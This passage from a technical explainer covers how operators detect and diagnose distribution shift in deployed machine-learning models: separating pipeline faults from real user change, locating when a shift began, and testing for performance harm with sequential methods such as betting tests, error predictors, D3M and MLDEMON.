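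These figures assume independent batches. If a third of false alarms are followed by another the next day, a confirming batch at the 0.01 level raises the probability of a real shift only to 40%. A broken pipeline will also easily produce a confirming batch, so the operators should check the pipeline while they wait.

### Ruling out a broken pipeline

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will probably cancel. If the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but those users are no more likely to cancel.

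The inputs alone can't show which of these explanations is right, and a wrong guess can lead to a large error in estimating the model's performance. Leest and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, without new labels. The first assumed that the users had changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had, but 0.16 when the matching had failed. The second assumed a recording fault. Its average error was 0.41 when the users had changed and 0.05 when the matching had failed.

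The operators therefore need records from the pipeline itself. Leest and colleagues list six common faults and the evidence that reveals each:

| Fault | What to check |
|---|---|
| One field is missing more often | Missing-value flags, recorded before the software fills the gaps |
| The software fails to match two tables | A success flag for each match |
| A scheduled update fails | The age of the stored data |
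| Live events arrive late | The delay between an event and its processing |
| A conversion rule changes | Whether the same raw values still give the same features |
| New code reaches part of the traffic | The code version used for each request |

A fault needs to be repaired, while a change in the users may require retraining the model. Retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the model. Some faults do much more damage than others, and the operators can estimate the damage by reproducing a fault in labelled reference data. If a field is now missing in 60% of requests, they delete it from 60% of the reference requests, fill the gaps as the live software does, and measure the model's accuracy again. Leest and colleagues also reweight the reference data to match the current mix of users, because the same fault can be harmless in one population and damaging in another.

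### When the shift began and what moved

The last time the CUSUM was at zero gives a single estimate of when a shift began. Saha and Ramdas (2025) show in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* how to calculate a range of plausible starting times after an alarm from any detector. Their method tests each past hour as a possible start and keeps those it can't reject.

In the CUSUM example, which used six hourly means, the alarm came in hour 6. If the shift began in hour 5, hours 3 and 4 were normal, but the scores in those two hours are 55 times as probable under a rise of 0.05 as under no shift. For 95% confidence, the method rejects a starting time when such a ratio reaches 2/(0.05 × r), where r is the probability that the monitor would have run until that time without a false alarm. Early on, r is close to 1 and the limit is about 40, so the method rejects hour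 5. It also rejects hour 6, which leaves hours 1 to 4 as plausible starting times. If the same data had arrived after 100 quiet days, r would be about 0.37 and the limit about 109, so hour 5 would remain plausible.

If the alarm is true, the range contains the true start of the shift with at least 95% probability. Saha and Ramdas prove that any monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm needs this condition, because after a false alarm no past hour is the right answer. Their basic method also assumes that the inputs are independent and that their distribution without a shift is known. The operators can compare the range with their records of software releases, marketing campaigns and changes at data suppliers.

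To find what moved, they can split the change in the mean score by group of users:

change in mean = sum of (new share × change in group mean) + sum of (change in share × old group mean).

Suppose the overall mean score has risen by 0.05. This could happen because an update raised the scores of app users, who send 10% of requests, by 0.5. It could also happen because the app's share of requests grew from 10% to 20%, if its users have always scored 0.5 higher than the rest. In the first case the operators should look at the update, and in the second they should look at where the new users came from. The groups or features that moved most in the alarm batch did so partly by chance, so they are worth checking again on later data.

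### Why the model may be unharmed

A model can stay accurate on new inputs if the rule it learned still works for them. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example with two well-separated classes, in which the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The inputs change a great deal, but the error rate of the best classifier for the original data rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

In another of their examples, the classes overlap and class 1 makes up 25% of the inputs at first. If its share grows to 75%, the classifier's error rate rises from 13% to 26%. If its share falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 9%. An input test could raise an alarm in either case.

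Even shifts designed to harm a model's performance often do little harm. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) removed parts of four datasets before training their models, then brought back the missing kinds of data. A test that used the true labels detected a rise in average error in only 1,218 of 7,273 such shifts, or 17%.

### Testing for harm when some labels arrive

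Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance that the operators choose. From labelled reference data they calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

L has to be valid at every check, but U has to be valid only once. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test requires independent data and a bounded measure of error, but the inputs and the labelling rule may change in any way, including gradually.

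In the simulation with overlapping classes, 1,000 reference labels put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm goes off only once L passes roughly 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a digit classifier on distorted images, with a tolerance of ten points. Of these distortions, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although a person would hardly notice it. In photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did unacceptable damage.

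Because L concerns the average error rate since the start, a long period with few errors can hide a recent increase. If the error rate is 13% for the first 10,000 labels and then doubles to 26%, the average takes about 11,700 more labels to pass 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the mean time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps.

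Timans and colleagues use bets to test whether the error rate is acceptable at every step, rather than on average. If the limit is 20%, one fair bet multiplies wealth by 1.3 after each wrong answer and by 0.925 after each right one. If the true error rate is 26%, wealth reaches 20 after about 290 labels on average. The operators can start this bet when an input alarm arrives and label a random sample of new requests until they have an answer. Starting the bet then avoids including losses from the quiet period.

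### Estimating harm without labels

When labels take months to arrive, operators can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In Amoukou and colleagues' method, these predictions can be inaccurate as long as they separate inputs with large errors from the rest. The method flags inputs whose predicted error is above a cut-off, chosen using labelled data so that at most 20% of the flagged inputs are flagged wrongly, and then monitors the share of live inputs that are flagged.

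Suppose 10% of reference inputs have large errors, and the second model flags 9% of all reference inputs, 7.5% correctly and 1.5% wrongly. If it later flags 20% of inputs, at least 18.5% should have large errors, as long as wrong flags still make up no more than 1.5% of all inputs. The full test also allows for sampling error, and its limit on false alarms depends on the rate of wrong flags not rising. In the experiments, this condition held only about half the time, but when it failed, the rise was often below one percentage point.

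On the four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers judged each method against the shifts it found when given true labels, so the two methods were judged on different sets of shifts. In a test closer to real use, models trained on US census data from one state in 2014 predicted incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

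Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models as a warning sign. Their monitor, D3M, works in three steps:

1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible predictions for each input.
2. Draw many batches from held-out normal data. For each batch, sample several alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers.
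3. Do the same for each live batch, and raise an alarm if its disagreement rate is above the 90th percentile of the normal ones.

The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier method that needs the original training data to train new models to disagree. Each figure is the share of harmful shifts detected at α = 0.10.

| Shift | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
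| Heart patients at other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Newly collected photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M takes less compute to run but is less consistent. Its detection rate on the heart data with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. It raised few alarms on hospital records where the model's accuracy hardly changed over several years.

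At α = 0.10, an hourly D3M test would raise a false alarm every ten hours on average, so it is better suited to checking input alarms than to running continuously. Its theory assumes that the correct answer for a given input hasn't changed. The test can also fail when the alternative models already disagree as much on familiar data as on new data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a harmful shift is then hardly more likely to cause an alarm than normal data. This failure is less likely when the original model is more accurate.

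### What no method can know without labels

If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, a monitor without labels is no more likely to raise an alarm, because it receives the same data it would have received anyway. This happens, for example, when new fraud looks like ordinary spending.

Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, prove that collecting labels only after an input alarm can fail badly, however slowly the data drift and whatever input detector is used. Labelling at regular intervals avoids this failure. Their method also labels continually, but more often when the inputs look unusual. In tests on eight data streams, each scored in three ways, it gave the best trade-off between labels and monitoring errors in 19 of 24 comparisons.

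The operators in the example should therefore label a small random sample every day, perhaps 50 of the 24,000 requests. At that rate, a new bet against an error rate of 26% would take about six days. Ginart and colleagues find that, in the worst case, halving the acceptable error in the accuracy estimate takes about eight times as many labels.

### Restarting the monitor

After a false alarm, the operators should keep the reference sample and reset the monitor. Adding the batch that raised the alarm to the reference sample is a mistake, and replacing the sample with that batch is worse. A daily batch that causes a false alarm for a rise is about 2.7 standard errors too high on average. If it became the whole reference sample, a test for a fall at the 0.01 level would raise a false alarm on about 27% of normal days.

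After a pipeline repair, the old reference is still valid, and the operators only need to leave the faulty data out of any running totals. After a lasting but harmless shift, the old reference would keep setting off alarms. The operators should first confirm with labels that the model still works, then build a new reference from data that arrived after the latest plausible start of the shift. If they retrain the model, they need a reference that matches the data they used to evaluate the new version.

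Collecting a new reference 20 times the size of a daily batch takes 20 days of traffic. With only two days of traffic in the reference, the daily test's power to detect the shift of 0.023 falls from 90% to 73%, once the threshold allows for the reference's own sampling error. Regular labels are especially valuable until the new reference is complete.

The false-alarm guarantee also starts over with each restart. With a mean time to false alarm of 100 days, the operators can expect the next false alarm about 100 days after each restart. If they instead allow each monitor a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, ten monitors run in succession could have about a 40% chance of raising at least one. To keep the total at 5%, they can allow the first monitor 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on. For a betting monitor, the alarm thresholds are then 40, 80, 160 and so on. In the example, each doubling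 delays detection of a shift of 0.05 by only about half an hour.

Some teams may prefer to update the reference automatically, for instance by using the previous seven days. This can hide a slow shift. If the mean score rises by 0.0002 a day, each new batch is only 0.0008 above the previous week's average. A daily test at the 0.01 level then raises an alarm on 1.4% of days, compared with 1% when there is no shift, even though the mean moves by 0.073 in a year. With a large fixed reference, the same test reaches 90% power after about 117 days.

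Conformal martingales that rank each input against all earlier ones can also miss a slow shift, because the shifted inputs become part of the comparison. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift. Updating the reference automatically is safer alongside a second, fixed reference from the last labelled evaluation. The recent reference helps to find sudden changes, and the fixed one shows how far the inputs have moved in total. The two tests share the false-alarm allowance. Operators should replace the fixed reference only when new labels show that the model still works.
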